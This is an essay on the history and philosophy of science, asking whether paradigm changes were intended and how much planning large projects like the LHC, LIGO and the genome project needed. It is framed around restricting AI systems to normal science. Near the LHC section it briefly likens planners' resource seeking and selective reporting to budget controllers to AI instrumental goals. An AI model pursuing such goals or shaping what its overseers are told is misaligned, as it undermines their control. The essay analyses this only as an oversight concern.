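Researchers have not found a sharp line that works in practice, either in the history or in the citation data. But Cavendish's measurement of how strongly two masses attract each other is very different from Einstein's replacement of Newton's theory. One way to compare such cases is by how much accepted work scientists had to revise. Cavendish's result required almost no revision. The discovery of X-rays left the theory of electricity intact, but physicists had to reconsider earlier experiments in which the rays might have been present unnoticed. Einstein's theory changed what physicists meant by space, time and gravity, although they could keep nearly all of Newton's predictions as good approximations.

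This ordering is enough for many purposes. A historian can call Cavendish's work normal and Einstein's revolutionary without deciding about X-rays. But someone who wanted to restrict an AI system to normal science would have to decide such cases and say whose framework the system must leave alone. If the rule forbade only changes on Einstein's scale, the system could still overturn the framework of a small speciality. If it forbade every change that a group of twenty-five specialists would find revolutionary, it would rule out discoveries that Kuhn thought happen regularly in ordinary research.

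## Did the authors of paradigm changes set out to make them?

If scientists who changed paradigms had usually set out to do so, an observer could recognise such research by its aim, before anyone knew the result. Papers, letters and notebooks by Planck, Copernicus, Einstein, Lavoisier and Darwin give a fairly good idea of what each was trying to do.

### Planck's energy elements

A closed oven at a steady temperature fills with black-body radiation, whose spectrum depends on the temperature but not on the material of the walls. Max Planck began to study this radiation in 1895, hoping to explain why the entropy of an isolated system never decreases. Ludwig Boltzmann thought this law was only statistical, so a decrease was possible but extremely improbable. Planck wanted a law without exceptions and tried to derive it from Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism.

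The historian Helge Kragh, in *Max Planck*, calls the account in many textbooks a myth: that Planck invented quanta to stop existing physics from predicting absurd amounts of energy at high frequencies. Lord Rayleigh published an early form of this prediction in 1900, but Planck ignored it and did not accept the theorem behind it.

Planck represented the oven walls by resonators, tiny electrical oscillators that each absorb and emit radiation at one frequency ν. Maxwell's theory gave him the energy density *u* of the radiation at that frequency,

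*u* = (8πν²/*c*³)*U*

where *c* is the speed of light and *U* is a resonator's average energy. He still needed *U* for each temperature. In 1899 he derived a value that agreed with the measurements, but the next year experimenters in Berlin found that it failed at long wavelengths. On 19 October 1900 he presented a formula that fitted all the data. He had reached it partly by guesswork, and he spent the next eight weeks looking for a justification.

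He found one by copying Boltzmann's treatment of gases, which relates entropy to the number of ways, *W*, of sharing out energy among the molecules. The relation is *S* = *k* ln *W*, where *k* is a constant. To have something to count, Planck divided the total energy of *N* resonators into *P* equal elements of size ε. The number of ways to share these out is

*W* = (*N* + *P* − 1)!/((*N* − 1)! *P*!)

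With three resonators and two elements, for example, there are six ways. Both elements can go to any one of the three, or one element each to any two. When *N* and *P* are large, the average energy is *U* = *P*ε/*N* and the entropy of each resonator is

*S* = *k*[(1 + *U*/ε) ln(1 + *U*/ε) − (*U*/ε) ln(*U*/ε)]

In thermodynamics d*S*/d*U* = 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, so

*U* = ε/(e^(ε/*kT*) − 1)

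This is the October formula if ε = *h*ν, where *h* is a new constant of nature. Boltzmann's final result did not depend on the size of his elements. But if Planck had let his own elements shrink to zero, *U* would have become *kT* at every frequency, which gives the wrong spectrum.

In his 1978 book, *Black-Body Theory and the Quantum Discontinuity, 1894-1912*, Kuhn rejected the usual reading that Planck meant a resonator could hold only energies of 0, *h*ν, 2*h*ν and so on. Potters sets out Kuhn's reasons in *Opening up HPS-debates*. Planck's derivation relied on Maxwell's theory, in which energy varies continuously, and he apparently saw no conflict. Boltzmann had used energy elements as an aid to counting, and Planck expected his own to be interchangeable with continuous ranges of energy. In his 1906 lectures, Planck still treated a resonator's energy as continuous.

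The historian Olivier Darrigol points to another piece of evidence in *Revisiting the Quantum Discontinuity*, a collection by Büttner, Darrigol and colleagues (2000). It is a sentence that he says historians almost never quote, in which Planck told his audience that if the total energy divided by ε was not a whole number, they could use a neighbouring whole number instead. But if every resonator held a whole number of energy elements of size ε, the total would always be a whole number of elements too, and no rounding would be needed.

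Martin Klein, Kuhn's main opponent, replied that the quanta were in the theory whatever Planck thought of them, because the formula can't be derived without them. Galison, in *Kuhn and the Quantum Controversy*, thought the question was peripheral to Planck's concerns and might have no definite answer. Darrigol agrees with Kuhn that Planck did not restrict the energy of his resonators, but disagrees that Planck followed Boltzmann faithfully, since that would have led him to *kT*. Darrigol thinks Planck left open how the resonators worked internally.

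None of these historians describes Planck as trying to overthrow the physics of his day. Klein accepted that Planck was not fully aware of how revolutionary his step was. In a 1931 letter quoted by Kragh, Planck called the elements "a purely formal assumption" that he had made because he needed a positive result no matter what. He published nothing on the subject between 1901 and 1906, and he did not accept until about 1908 that existing physics could not explain *h*. According to Büttner and colleagues, physicists did not widely acknowledge that they would have to revise the foundations of physics until the 1911 Solvay conference in Brussels. The crisis therefore seems to have followed Planck's step instead of causing it.

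Planck's method was also typical of normal science, because he used a solved problem as a model for a new one. Potters notes that Kuhn said Boltzmann's counting could be seen as a paradigm for Planck. The new problem differed from Boltzmann's in a way that Planck did not fully understand, and copying Boltzmann's method led him outside the framework it came from.

### Copernicus and the equant

Ancient astronomers assumed that the heavens move in circles at constant speed. In Ptolemy's system, a planet moves on a small circle whose centre travels round a large one. The small circle's centre moves at a steady rate as seen from the equant, a point to one side of the middle of the large circle, so its actual speed is proportional to its distance from the equant. If the large circle has a radius of 1 and the equant is a distance *e* from its middle, that distance ranges from 1 − *e* to 1 + *e*.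 Ptolemy put *e* at 0.1 for Mars, so the fastest speed was 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22, times the slowest.

Copernicus thought the equant broke the rule of constant speed. In the *Commentariolus*, a short manuscript he had written by 1514, he accepted that Ptolemy's system agreed with the numbers but complained about the equant. He said he had looked for an arrangement in which everything moved uniformly about its proper centre. His aim was conservative, since he wanted to keep an ancient principle more strictly than Ptolemy had.

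But Copernicus's objection to the equant does not explain why he made the earth move. Ibn al-Shatir, a fourteenth-century astronomer in Damascus, had already removed the equant by adding small circles, while leaving the earth at rest. Historians still disagree about how Copernicus got from removing the equant to moving the earth. He knew that a moving earth would shock people. In the preface to *De revolutionibus* (1543), he told the pope that he had held the book back for years because he feared scorn, and he cited ancient writers who had also believed that the earth moves.

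Few astronomers believed Copernicus in the sixteenth century. In *Proofs and Research Programmes* (2025), a collection edited by Frigg, Alexander and colleagues, Vincenzo Crupi discusses whether they should have. Many historians and philosophers hold that there were no compelling grounds for preferring Copernicus's system before 1600, since astronomers could account for every known observation with the earth at rest. Kuhn thought its greater "harmony" could appeal only to a small group of mathematical astronomers. Lakatos and Elie Zahar replied that known facts gave Copernicus more support, because his rivals had to adjust their system to fit them. For example, Mars appears to move backwards only when it is opposite the sun. This follows from Copernicus's system, in which the earth is then overtaking Mars, but Ptolemy had to build it into his. Crupi defends an updated version of their argument.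 If he is right, Copernicus had good reasons for his system.

### Einstein's two papers

In May 1905 Albert Einstein wrote to his friend Conrad Habicht about four papers. He called the first, on light, "very revolutionary". He didn't say that of the fourth, a rough draft on the electrodynamics of moving bodies that became the special theory of relativity, though he did say it would modify the theory of space and time.

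Einstein began the relativity paper with an awkward feature of Maxwell's theory. Moving a magnet towards a loop of wire produces the same current as moving the loop towards the magnet at the same speed. Physicists explained the first current by an electric field around the moving magnet, and the second by a force on the moving wire, with no electric field. Einstein thought one effect should not need two explanations. He kept Maxwell's equations but gave up the assumption that all observers agree about which events happen at the same time.

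In the paper on light, he compared radiation with a gas. The chance of finding all *n* molecules of a gas in a part *V* of their container, whose volume is *V*₀, is (*V*/*V*₀)ⁿ. For high-frequency radiation with total energy *E*, he calculated that the corresponding chance is

(*V*/*V*₀)^(*E*/*h*ν)

in modern notation. The radiation therefore behaves as if it consisted of *E*/*h*ν separate particles, each with energy *h*ν. He applied this idea to experiments in which light knocks electrons out of metal.

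Both problems had occupied Einstein for years. Büttner and colleagues describe about ten letters from 1899 to 1901 in which he told his future wife, Mileva Marić, about his reading of Planck. By April 1901 he had doubts about Planck's use of resonators, and in May he was reading about the electron experiments. The letter to Habicht shows that Einstein recognised the importance of the paper on light, but he wrote it about two months after finishing the paper, so the letter is weak evidence that he had set out to start a revolution.

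Leading theorists took up relativity within a few years, but most physicists rejected Einstein's idea that light consists of particles until Arthur Compton's X-ray experiments in 1923. In a lecture in London in 1921, Einstein described relativity as the natural continuation of centuries of work, not a revolutionary act.

### Lavoisier's plan

Antoine Lavoisier came closest to announcing a paradigm change in advance. Guerlac (1961) prints the documents in *Lavoisier—The Crucial Year*. In a sealed note of November 1772, Lavoisier recorded that sulphur and phosphorus gain weight when they burn because they take in a great deal of air. He had also turned litharge, an oxide of lead, back into metal and collected at least a thousand times its volume of air. He sealed the note because he was afraid of giving his friends a hint of his findings in conversation.

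On 20 February 1773, Lavoisier wrote a memorandum planning a long series of experiments on the air that bodies absorb and release. The subject seemed to him bound to cause "a revolution in physics and in chemistry". He wrote that earlier chemists had found separate pieces of a great chain, and that he would repeat all their work with new precautions to join the pieces into a theory. He listed the processes that fix air in bodies, including plant growth, breathing and burning, and decided to begin with those.

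Lavoisier's planning was outcome-directed, since he chose the experiments for what he expected to learn from them, but he did not know what theory they would lead to. He was unsure whether the air in bodies was ordinary air or something extracted from it, and chemists had not yet identified oxygen. He does not mention phlogiston in the memorandum, but in a draft of October 1772 he had written that phosphorus gives up phlogiston as it absorbs air. He did not openly attack the phlogiston theory until 1785.

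Others also expected a revolution. In a chemistry textbook of 1773, Antoine Baumé reported that some physicists thought "fixed air", now called carbon dioxide, would replace phlogiston and completely transform chemistry. Baumé disagreed, but Lavoisier quoted the passage the following year.

Donovan, in *The Chemical Revolution and the Modern Image of Science*, describes Lavoisier and his peers as specialists who avoided grand systems and worked on problems they could solve. This is compatible with Lavoisier's plan in the memorandum to repeat known experiments more carefully and connect their results. But he had to change which problems chemists studied. Continental chemists had not thought that air took part in chemical reactions. *Artificial intelligence for science* notes that he had to bring air into chemistry himself, whereas a program that reconstructs his discovery is given it as an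 input. In 1791 Lavoisier wrote to a colleague that all the young chemists were adopting his theory, and concluded that the revolution had happened.

### Darwin's notebooks

In July 1837, nine months after returning from his voyage on the *Beagle*, Charles Darwin started a notebook on how species change. He was trying to explain particular facts, such as why the extinct animals of South America resembled the living ones and why neighbouring islands in the Galápagos had different but similar species. By early 1838 he had written in the notebook that his theory would also affect the study of instinct, heredity and the mind. He worked out natural selection that autumn, after reading Thomas Malthus on population.

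Darwin published his theory of natural selection 21 years after he conceived it. In 1844 he wrote an essay of about 230 pages on it and asked his wife to have it printed if he died. He also told the botanist Joseph Hooker that saying species change was "like confessing a murder". He then spent eight years working mainly on barnacles. In 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace sent him a paper with much the same theory, and *On the Origin of Species* appeared the following year. Near the end of the book, Darwin predicted "a considerable revolution in natural history".

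Many biographers attribute Darwin's delay in publishing to fear of the reaction, while the historian John van Wyhe has argued that he was finishing other work first. Either way, for most of those years Darwin knew which theory he wanted other naturalists to accept. He collected evidence from animal breeders and worked out answers to objections. This was planning towards a known end, but he could do it only after he had found the theory.

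### Cohen's list

In *Revolution in science* (1985), the historian of science I. Bernard Cohen looked for scientists who had explicitly called their own work revolutionary. After about fifteen years of research with students and assistants, he named only sixteen. They include Lavoisier, Darwin, Einstein, the mathematician Georg Cantor, James Watson, and Alfred Wegener, who proposed that the continents drift. Copernicus and Planck are not on the list.

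This small number does not show that such aims are rare. Cohen could count only scientists who used the word, and he expected few examples before the late seventeenth century. When Copernicus wrote about revolutions, he meant circular motions in the heavens. *Against revolutions* traces the familiar view of the history of science as a series of revolutions to the decades around 1900, so earlier scientists may have described an equally ambitious aim in other terms. Some may also have kept their hopes to themselves. A list of people who made the claim also shows little about when they made it. Lavoisier wrote his memorandum before most of his experiments, but Darwin's prediction comes at the end of his book.

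Calling one's work revolutionary does not make it so either. Cohen found three eighteenth-century scientists who made the claim: Lavoisier; Robert Symmer, who worked on electricity; and Jean-Paul Marat, the future political revolutionary, who wrote about fire and light. Only Lavoisier persuaded his contemporaries and later historians. Cohen gave great weight to whether contemporaries called an event a revolution. His reviewer in The New York Review of Books objected that whether an event is a revolution depends on the event, not on what people said about it. The objection matters less when the question is what scientists wanted, because what they said is at least some evidence of that.

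### Young or new to the field

Kuhn wrote in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that the people who invent new paradigms are almost always "either very young or very new to the field". He thought such people are less committed to the old rules because they have had less practice following them.

| | First known statement of the idea | Age | Main publication | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copernicus | By 1514 | 41 at most | 1543 | 70 |
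| Lavoisier | 1772 | 29 | 1789 | 45 |
| Darwin | 1838 | 29 | 1859 | 50 |
| Planck | 1900 | 42 | 1900 | 42 |
| Einstein | 1905 | 26 | 1905 | 26 |

Lavoisier, Darwin and Einstein fit the claim, but Copernicus and Planck were neither especially young nor new to their fields. Copernicus had been making astronomical observations since the 1490s, and Planck had worked on thermodynamics for two decades. Planck had studied black-body radiation for five years, and a definition of "new" loose enough to include him on that basis would include almost every scientist.

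Kuhn admitted that his claim about youth needed systematic investigation. Benjamin Jones and Bruce Weinberg studied 525 Nobel laureates in *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity* (2011). The average age at which the physicists did their prizewinning work rose from the late thirties to around fifty over the twentieth century. It fell for a time during the development of quantum mechanics, which supports Kuhn. But youth is clearly not a general requirement for important discoveries, and most of those do not change a paradigm.

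David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond, in *Planck's Principle* (1978), asked whether younger British scientists accepted evolution sooner than older ones. They did, but age explained less than a tenth of the variation. The evidence about newcomers is better. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin looked at 452 eminent life scientists who died during their careers. After a death, people who had not worked with the scientist published about 8% more papers in that speciality. Many were outsiders to it, and an unusually large share of the additional papers became highly cited. This suggests that established leaders can keep newcomers out, but high citation counts don't show that the newcomers' papers created a new paradigm.

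### Aims and routes

A scientist can aim at a revolution without knowing what it will consist of. Of the five, only Lavoisier clearly did this before doing most of the work. Darwin saw early that his theory would have wide consequences, but he had started with puzzles about fossils and islands.

In these cases, a scientist more often worked on a limited problem and changed the framework if the problem seemed to require it. Copernicus wanted uniform motion, and Einstein wanted a single explanation for the magnet and the wire. Neither treated the existing framework as fixed, but each kept a part of it that he considered more important. Planck did too, though less knowingly. He wrote in his 1931 letter that he had been prepared to give up any of his beliefs about physics except the two laws of thermodynamics. A rule against aiming at a revolution would probably not have stopped any of the three.

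None of the five planned a route to a paradigm he could already describe. A scientist who can describe the new paradigm has already discovered it, and then has to develop it and persuade others, as Darwin did. Newton similarly planned his sequence of models from laws he already had.

All five men succeeded, however, and we cannot tell from successes alone whether aiming at a revolution helps. Suppose that 1,000 scientists aim at one and 10 succeed, while a million others work on ordinary puzzles and 40 of them change a paradigm without meaning to. Four-fifths of paradigm changes would then be unintended, but scientists who aimed at a revolution would have a 1% chance of changing a paradigm, 250 times the 0.004% chance for the others.

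Nobody knows how often people who try to change a framework succeed, because historians rarely study the ones who failed. The evidence about scientists who change a framework only when a problem seems to require it has the same gap. Clairaut, for example, was as willing to change Newton's law of gravity to explain the moon's motion as Einstein was to change the theory of time, but Clairaut was wrong.

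## How much planning does normal science need at large scale?

Planck and Einstein worked out their ideas largely alone. Other research takes thousands of people and several decades, even when nobody involved expects to replace the accepted theory. Three examples are the search for the Higgs boson, the detection of gravitational waves and the Human Genome Project.

### The Higgs boson

In the standard model of particle physics, the W boson, which carries the weak nuclear force, gets its mass from a field that fills all of space. The Higgs boson is the particle of this field. When physicists discovered the W boson in 1983, they had not yet found the Higgs boson, and the theory did not predict the Higgs boson's mass. They could still argue that a powerful enough collider was bound to find something.

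Suppose that there is no Higgs boson, and calculate how strongly two W bosons scatter off each other in a head-on collision. The result is roughly

*a* = *E*²/(32π*v*²)

where *E* is the energy of the collision and *v* is a constant, about 246 GeV, that physicists know from the strength of the weak force. (The mass of a proton is equivalent to about 1 GeV, and 1,000 GeV is 1 TeV.) Quantum mechanics turns numbers like *a* into probabilities, which can add up to one only if *a* is no more than ½. At 100 GeV, *a* is about 0.002. At 1 TeV it is 0.16, and at about 1.7 TeV it reaches ½. Including collisions between Z bosons, the W's neutral partners, lowers the limit to about 1.2 TeV. Above this energy, the calculation gives probabilities greater than one. A Higgs boson lighter than about 1 TeV would add a term that cancels the growth.

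*Lectures on perturbative unitarity and decoupling in Higgs physics* (2022) describes two possibilities if there is no Higgs boson. Either some other new particle appears below the limit, or the W bosons start to interact so strongly that the approximation behind the formula fails. *Physics searches at the LHC* (2009) stresses that in the second case real probabilities would stay below one, and the effects would probably be large enough to see at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's particle collider near Geneva. Physicists called this a "no-lose theorem". According to *BSM Lessons from the SM Higgs* (2015), the theorem offered an "absolute guarantee" of new discoveries, and physicists used it heavily to argue for building the LHC.

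Few research problems have come closer to Kuhn's idea of a puzzle with an assured solution. But physicists were more confident that there was something to find than that they could detect it. *Strong WW interactions at the LHC*, written before the collider ran, warned that in the worst case the effect would be difficult but not impossible to observe. The argument also didn't guarantee that the discovery would fit the standard model, because the alternatives to a Higgs boson might have required a new theory.

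The LHC project is generally said to have begun at a workshop in Lausanne in March 1984, though Lyn Evans, who led the construction, says in *The Large Hadron Collider* (2011) that it began much earlier. The theory put the Higgs boson's mass below about 800 GeV, so the LHC's two main detectors had to be able to find it at any mass up to that limit. In July 2012 the two detector teams, each with about 3,000 scientists, announced a new particle with a mass of about 125 GeV. *Advanced engineering design as practiced today* (2012) puts the collider's final cost at 4.6 billion Swiss francs.

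### LIGO

According to Einstein's theory of gravity, accelerating masses send out waves that stretch space in one direction and squeeze it in another. In 1972 Rainer Weiss, a physicist at MIT, proposed detecting them by sending laser light along two arms at right angles and comparing the beams when they return. A wave of strength *h* changes the difference between the lengths of the arms by

Δ*L* = *hL*

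where *L* is the length of each arm. LIGO, the observatory that grew out of this design, has arms four kilometres long. The first wave it detected had a strength of about 10⁻²¹, so Δ*L* was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, a few thousandths of the width of a proton.

In *Electromagnetically coupled broadband gravitational antenna*, Weiss also listed what would limit the detector's sensitivity, such as ground vibrations and laser noise. His list had much the same use as Lakatos's positive heuristic, because later designers could see in advance what they would have to correct.

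LIGO had no equivalent of the no-lose theorem. Physicists were confident that gravitational waves existed, because by the late 1970s they had seen two stars spiralling together at the rate Einstein's theory predicted. But they did not know how strong the waves reaching the earth would be. A 1981 MIT proposal described its estimates as "poor as they may be". The builders therefore set targets for sensitivity, which they could plan for, rather than for the number of detections. Construction began in 1994. The first detectors found no waves between 2002 and 2010. On 14 September 2015, an upgraded version picked up waves from two black holes that had merged 1.3 billion years earlier, while staff were still testing it. By then the US National Science Foundation had spent about $1.1 billion on LIGO, and about 1,000 scientists signed the paper reporting the detection.

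### The Human Genome Project

The people who planned the Human Genome Project could say in advance what it would produce, which was the sequence of the roughly 3 billion chemical letters in human DNA. A committee of the US National Research Council recommended the project in 1988, although the committee's chairman, Bruce Alberts, later said its members weren't sure even 99.9% accuracy was possible. Work began in 1990, and Congress expected to pay about $3 billion and wait until 2005.

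The Human Genome Project's final goals required scientists to sequence 95% of the part of the genome that contains genes, with no more than one error in 10,000 letters, and to be able to sequence 500 million letters a year for less than 25 cents each. By November 2002 they could sequence 1.4 billion a year for less than 9 cents each, according to the Human Genome Project Information Archive's *U.S. Human Genome Project Research Goals*. The planners had rewritten their first five-year plan after three years because the work was going faster than expected, and in 1998 they brought the finishing date forward to 2003.

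The Human Genome Project met its target. *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, reported a cost of $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. It counted hundreds of scientists at 20 centres, whereas yourgenome's *The Human Genome Project* counts thousands. The sequence qualified as "finished" with about 8% of the genome still missing, because the definition allowed gaps that the technology of the time could not read reliably. Scientists did not publish the full sequence until 2022.

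| | Higgs boson | LIGO | Human genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to result | 1984–2012 | 1972–2015 | 1988–2003 |
| Cost | 4.6 billion Swiss francs | About $1.1 billion | $2.7 billion (1991 dollars) |
| People | About 6,000 in the two main experiments | About 1,000 | Hundreds or thousands |
| Success, as defined beforehand | Find the particle anywhere up to 800 GeV | Reach a target sensitivity | Sequence 95% of the gene-containing part, 99.99% accurately |

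### Planned measurements with unplanned results

A project can also go to plan and find something its planners did not expect. In 1988 a Berkeley group, later led by Saul Perlmutter, began searching for distant exploding stars to measure how quickly gravity was slowing the expansion of the universe. Brian Schmidt and Nicholas Suntzeff started a rival team in 1994. Both teams used a type of exploding star that always reaches nearly the same brightness, so they could work out each star's distance from how faint it looked.

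Perlmutter's group had to plan carefully because large telescopes must be booked in advance, and nobody can predict when a particular star will explode. The group photographed thousands of galaxies just after a new moon and again about three weeks later. By comparing the pictures, they could count on finding several new supernovae in time for the nights they had booked.

The slowing depends on what the universe contains:

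*q* = Ω*ₘ*/2 − Ω_Λ

where Ω*ₘ* is the density of matter and Ω_Λ that of a constant dark energy, both as fractions of the density that would make space flat. A positive *q* means the expansion is slowing. Without dark energy, *q* cannot be negative. In 1998 both teams found that it was. Schmidt's team reported that the stars were 10 to 15% farther away than they should have been in a universe with little matter and no dark energy, which made them about a fifth fainter. With the values cosmologists now use, roughly 0.3 and 0.7, *q* is −0.55, so the expansion is speeding up.

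Kamiokande, a tank holding 3,000 tonnes of water in a Japanese mine, began looking for decaying protons in 1983. Some theories that unified the forces of nature predicted that a proton would last about 10³¹ years on average. The water contained about 10³³ protons, so roughly 100 should have decayed each year. The physicists saw none. They also had to study the neutrinos that cosmic rays create in the atmosphere, because a neutrino hitting the water could look like a decaying proton. They found fewer muon neutrinos than they expected.

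In 1998 physicists at a larger detector, Super-Kamiokande, found only about half as many muon neutrinos coming up through the earth as coming down from the sky. Muon neutrinos can turn into another kind as they travel. The chance that one has not changed is close to

*P* = 1 − sin²(1.27 *DL*/*E*)

where *L* is the distance in kilometres, *E* the energy in GeV, and *D*, about 0.0025, the difference between the squares of two neutrino masses. For a neutrino of 1 GeV from directly overhead, *L* is about 15 and *P* is over 99%. From the far side of the earth, *L* is about 12,800, and *P* varies so quickly with energy that it averages one half. Neutrinos can do this only if they have mass, and the standard model had given them none.

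Super-Kamiokande's designers had neutrinos in mind, so its result was less accidental than the shortage at Kamiokande. But a funder who wanted only work within accepted theories would probably have approved all of these projects. Their planners chose what to measure and how precisely, but those choices didn't limit what they could find.

### Do large teams mostly do normal science?

These results may be exceptions. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Wu, Wang and Evans compared more than 65 million papers, patents and software products using the disruption index, on which a work scores highly if later authors cite it without citing its sources. Smaller teams scored higher. An earlier version, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), reports that papers' disruption scores fell by 70% as teams grew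 from one member to fifty. Single-author papers were as likely as papers by teams of five to be among the most cited 5%, but 72% more likely to be among the most disruptive 5%. Nearly two-thirds of the effect remained when Wu, Wang and Evans compared papers by the same scientist and controlled for the papers' content.

Petersen and colleagues object that much of this analysis ranks papers by percentile, which makes tiny differences look large. For example, the 2001 paper on the human genome scores −0.017 on a scale from −1 to 1, yet that puts it in the bottom 6%. Papers with long reference lists also tend to score lower, and this one cites 452 works, whereas Watson and Crick's paper on DNA cites six. After allowing for such factors, Petersen and colleagues found a very small effect of team size, which became positive for teams of eight or more. But they counted citations for only five years.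 Lin, Li and Wu (2025) argue in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* that this is too short, because the work of small teams often takes a decade or more to have its full effect.

In October 2026, *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) challenged the finding that disruption falls with team size. When Huang and Xie randomly removed references from larger teams' papers until their lists were as short as those of single authors, the trend reversed. They also proposed a new index that compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the scores. On this index, disruption rises with team size, from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. If you pick a Nobel prizewinning paper and an ordinary one at random, the new index ranks the prizewinner higher 98% of the time, compared with 73% for the old one.

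Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, replied that the new index rates almost all important papers as disruptive. Of the 511 prizewinning papers they examined, 107 had negative scores on the old index, and 106 of those had positive scores on the new one. To see why, suppose that 1,000 later papers cite a paper, and that only 100 papers have ever cited one of its references. Even if all 100 also cite the paper itself, the score for that reference is (900 − 100)/1,000 = 0.8. A heavily cited paper therefore gets a high score from every rarely cited reference, even if the paper only extended earlier work. They also found that, among papers with equally long reference lists, those by teams were still more likely than those by single authors to be in the bottom 5% of the old index.

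This is a serious problem for the new index, especially as larger teams' papers tend to get more citations. But it doesn't make the 70% figure reliable, since reference lists clearly affect the old index too. Large teams may well do more to extend existing ideas, but the size of the difference is uncertain, and even a large difference would be weak evidence about any particular project. According to the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, Wu, Wang and Evans accept that some experiments, such as the LHC, are so expensive that only one huge collaboration can do them.

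### Getting the collider built

The no-lose theorem applied equally to the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas, which would have had almost three times the LHC's energy. According to *Story of a journey* (2010), the Texas collider had the same goal of finding a Higgs boson up to the theoretical limit. Congress cancelled it in 1993. The physics was equally promising for both colliders, so the LHC's success also depended on how well its planners dealt with governments, suppliers and accidents.

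Luciano Maiani, CERN's director-general from 1999 to 2003, describes these problems in an interview with the historian Luisa Bonolis, *The LHC Timeline* (2017). After the American cancellation, several European governments asked why they should still pay. Christopher Llewellyn Smith, then director-general, and Evans offered them a cheaper collider with a third of its magnets missing, and asked for two years to find the rest of the money abroad. Many people thought this design could not work. CERN's member states approved it in December 1994, and two years later, with money from countries including Japan and the United States, they approved the full machine. At the same meeting they cut CERN's budget, because Germany wanted to pay less after reunification.

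In 2000 CERN was about to close LEP, an older collider whose tunnel the LHC needed, when physicists working on LEP saw hints of a Higgs boson at about 114 GeV. They asked for another year, which would have cost about 120 million francs. Luciano Maiani, CERN's director-general, refused because he calculated that a year's data could not settle the matter. When he heard the following January that LEP's main power lines were still in place, he said he would cut them himself if they were there in a week. The Higgs boson turned out to be heavier, so the hints were misleading.

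The following year, firms asked for about 30% more for the magnets than CERN had planned. Maiani ordered a complete estimate and found that the project would cost 850 million francs more than expected. That figure included computing and installation, which CERN had never counted as part of the LHC. Maiani also learned that Evans had spent 120 million on prototypes with Llewellyn Smith's permission. He cut other research and hired the public relations firm Saatchi & Saatchi to help him talk to the governments.

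The collider started up on 10 September 2008. Nine days later a faulty connection between two magnets failed, releasing several tonnes of helium and shifting magnets that weighed 27.5 tonnes each. A student on duty wrote that there would be no beam for at least a week, but there was none for over a year, according to *A Brief History for the Search and Discovery of the Higgs Particle* (2014). Engineers had to remove 51 main magnets, according to Lamont's *LHC* (2009).

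Solving these problems required outcome-directed planning but no change in the standard model. The planners had to forecast how ministers, companies and colleagues would react. They also pursued instrumental goals of the kind that worry AI researchers when they sought money, closed a competing project and chose what to tell the people who controlled their budget.

### Whose plan was it?

No one person planned the LHC from beginning to end. CERN's *Switching on the Large Hadron Collider* credits five successive directors-general with taking the LHC from idea to reality, and a sixth was in charge when the experiments found the Higgs boson. Committees of physicists recommended what to build, governments decided what they would pay for, and engineers such as Giorgio Brianti, who designed magnets that could guide two beams at once, worked out how to build it. In the Human Genome Project, the funding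 agencies set the goals and revised them at workshops, while the 20 centres did the sequencing. Weiss worked on LIGO from the first design to the detection, but he depended on hundreds of people who understood parts of it better than he did.

These projects could divide the work because someone had specified what each part had to do. A team making a magnet needed to know the field it had to produce, and a sequencing centre needed to know the permitted error rate. Most teams could treat their own task as a puzzle without considering the rest of the plan. This somewhat supports proposals to divide AI work into bounded services.

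But a few people had to check that the parts fitted together, decide what to give up and keep the governments' support. They needed a much broader view than the magnet builders did, though none of them had to foresee all 28 years. In 2001, for example, every group at CERN knew its own costs, but nobody knew the total until Maiani asked for it.

Planning sometimes meant keeping a choice open. Before work on the tunnel for the LEP collider began in 1983, several countries wanted it as narrow as possible so that LEP would be cheap enough to win approval. Others wanted room for a proton collider later. They compromised on a tunnel wide enough for one ring of proton magnets, although a proton collider seemed to need two. In 1985, Brianti presented his design for putting both beams in one ring of magnets.

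## Does changing a framework take a different kind of thinking?

The LHC needed decades of planning, although its builders were not trying to replace the standard model. Replacing a theory might take even more planning, or a different kind of thinking in which planning matters less. Kuhn does not settle this question. Nickles remarks in *Normal Science* that Kuhn's most informative description of revolutionary science is that it is not normal. He suggests that whatever is worth keeping in Kuhn's treatment of revolutions may depend on Kuhn's account of how normal scientists think.

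### Simon's view

Herbert Simon thought that every kind of discovery was ordinary problem-solving. In *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981) accepted that science involves more people and time than a laboratory puzzle and often has vaguer goals. But they argued that scientists still break a large problem into smaller ones and use heuristics to search for solutions, as anyone would with a puzzle.

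Simon and colleagues did expect normal science and paradigm change to look different. An expert often has little need to search, because she recognises the type of problem and has a method designed for it. A beginner has to use methods that work on almost any problem, such as trying a solution, seeing how it differs from what he wants, and changing it to reduce the difference. They compared normal science to the expert's work and revolutionary science to the beginner's, since nobody has expert methods for an unexplored field. On this view, people who change paradigms search more than normal scientists do and use cruder methods.

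Their main evidence was BACON, a computer program Langley developed in the late 1970s. BACON takes a table of measurements and tries to find a quantity that is the same in every row. It divides one column by another if they rise together, and multiplies them if one rises as the other falls. It then adds the result to the table as a new column and repeats the process.

These rules are enough to find Kepler's third law. In the table below, *D* is a planet's average distance from the sun as a multiple of the earth's, and *P* is the number of years it takes to orbit the sun. *Rediscovering Kepler's Third Law* (Wolfram, 2019) gives the distances and periods, and the other columns are calculated from them.

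| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.607 | 0.622 | 1.000 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.176 | 0.850 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.234 | 1.000 |

The distance *D* and the period *P* rise together, so BACON divides *D* by *P*. *D*/*P* falls as *D* rises, so BACON multiplies them and gets *D*²/*P*. That rises as *D*/*P* falls, so BACON multiplies those two terms and gets *D*³/*P*², which is the same for all three planets. The cube of the distance is therefore proportional to the square of the period. Kepler found this in 1618, nine years after he published his first two laws.

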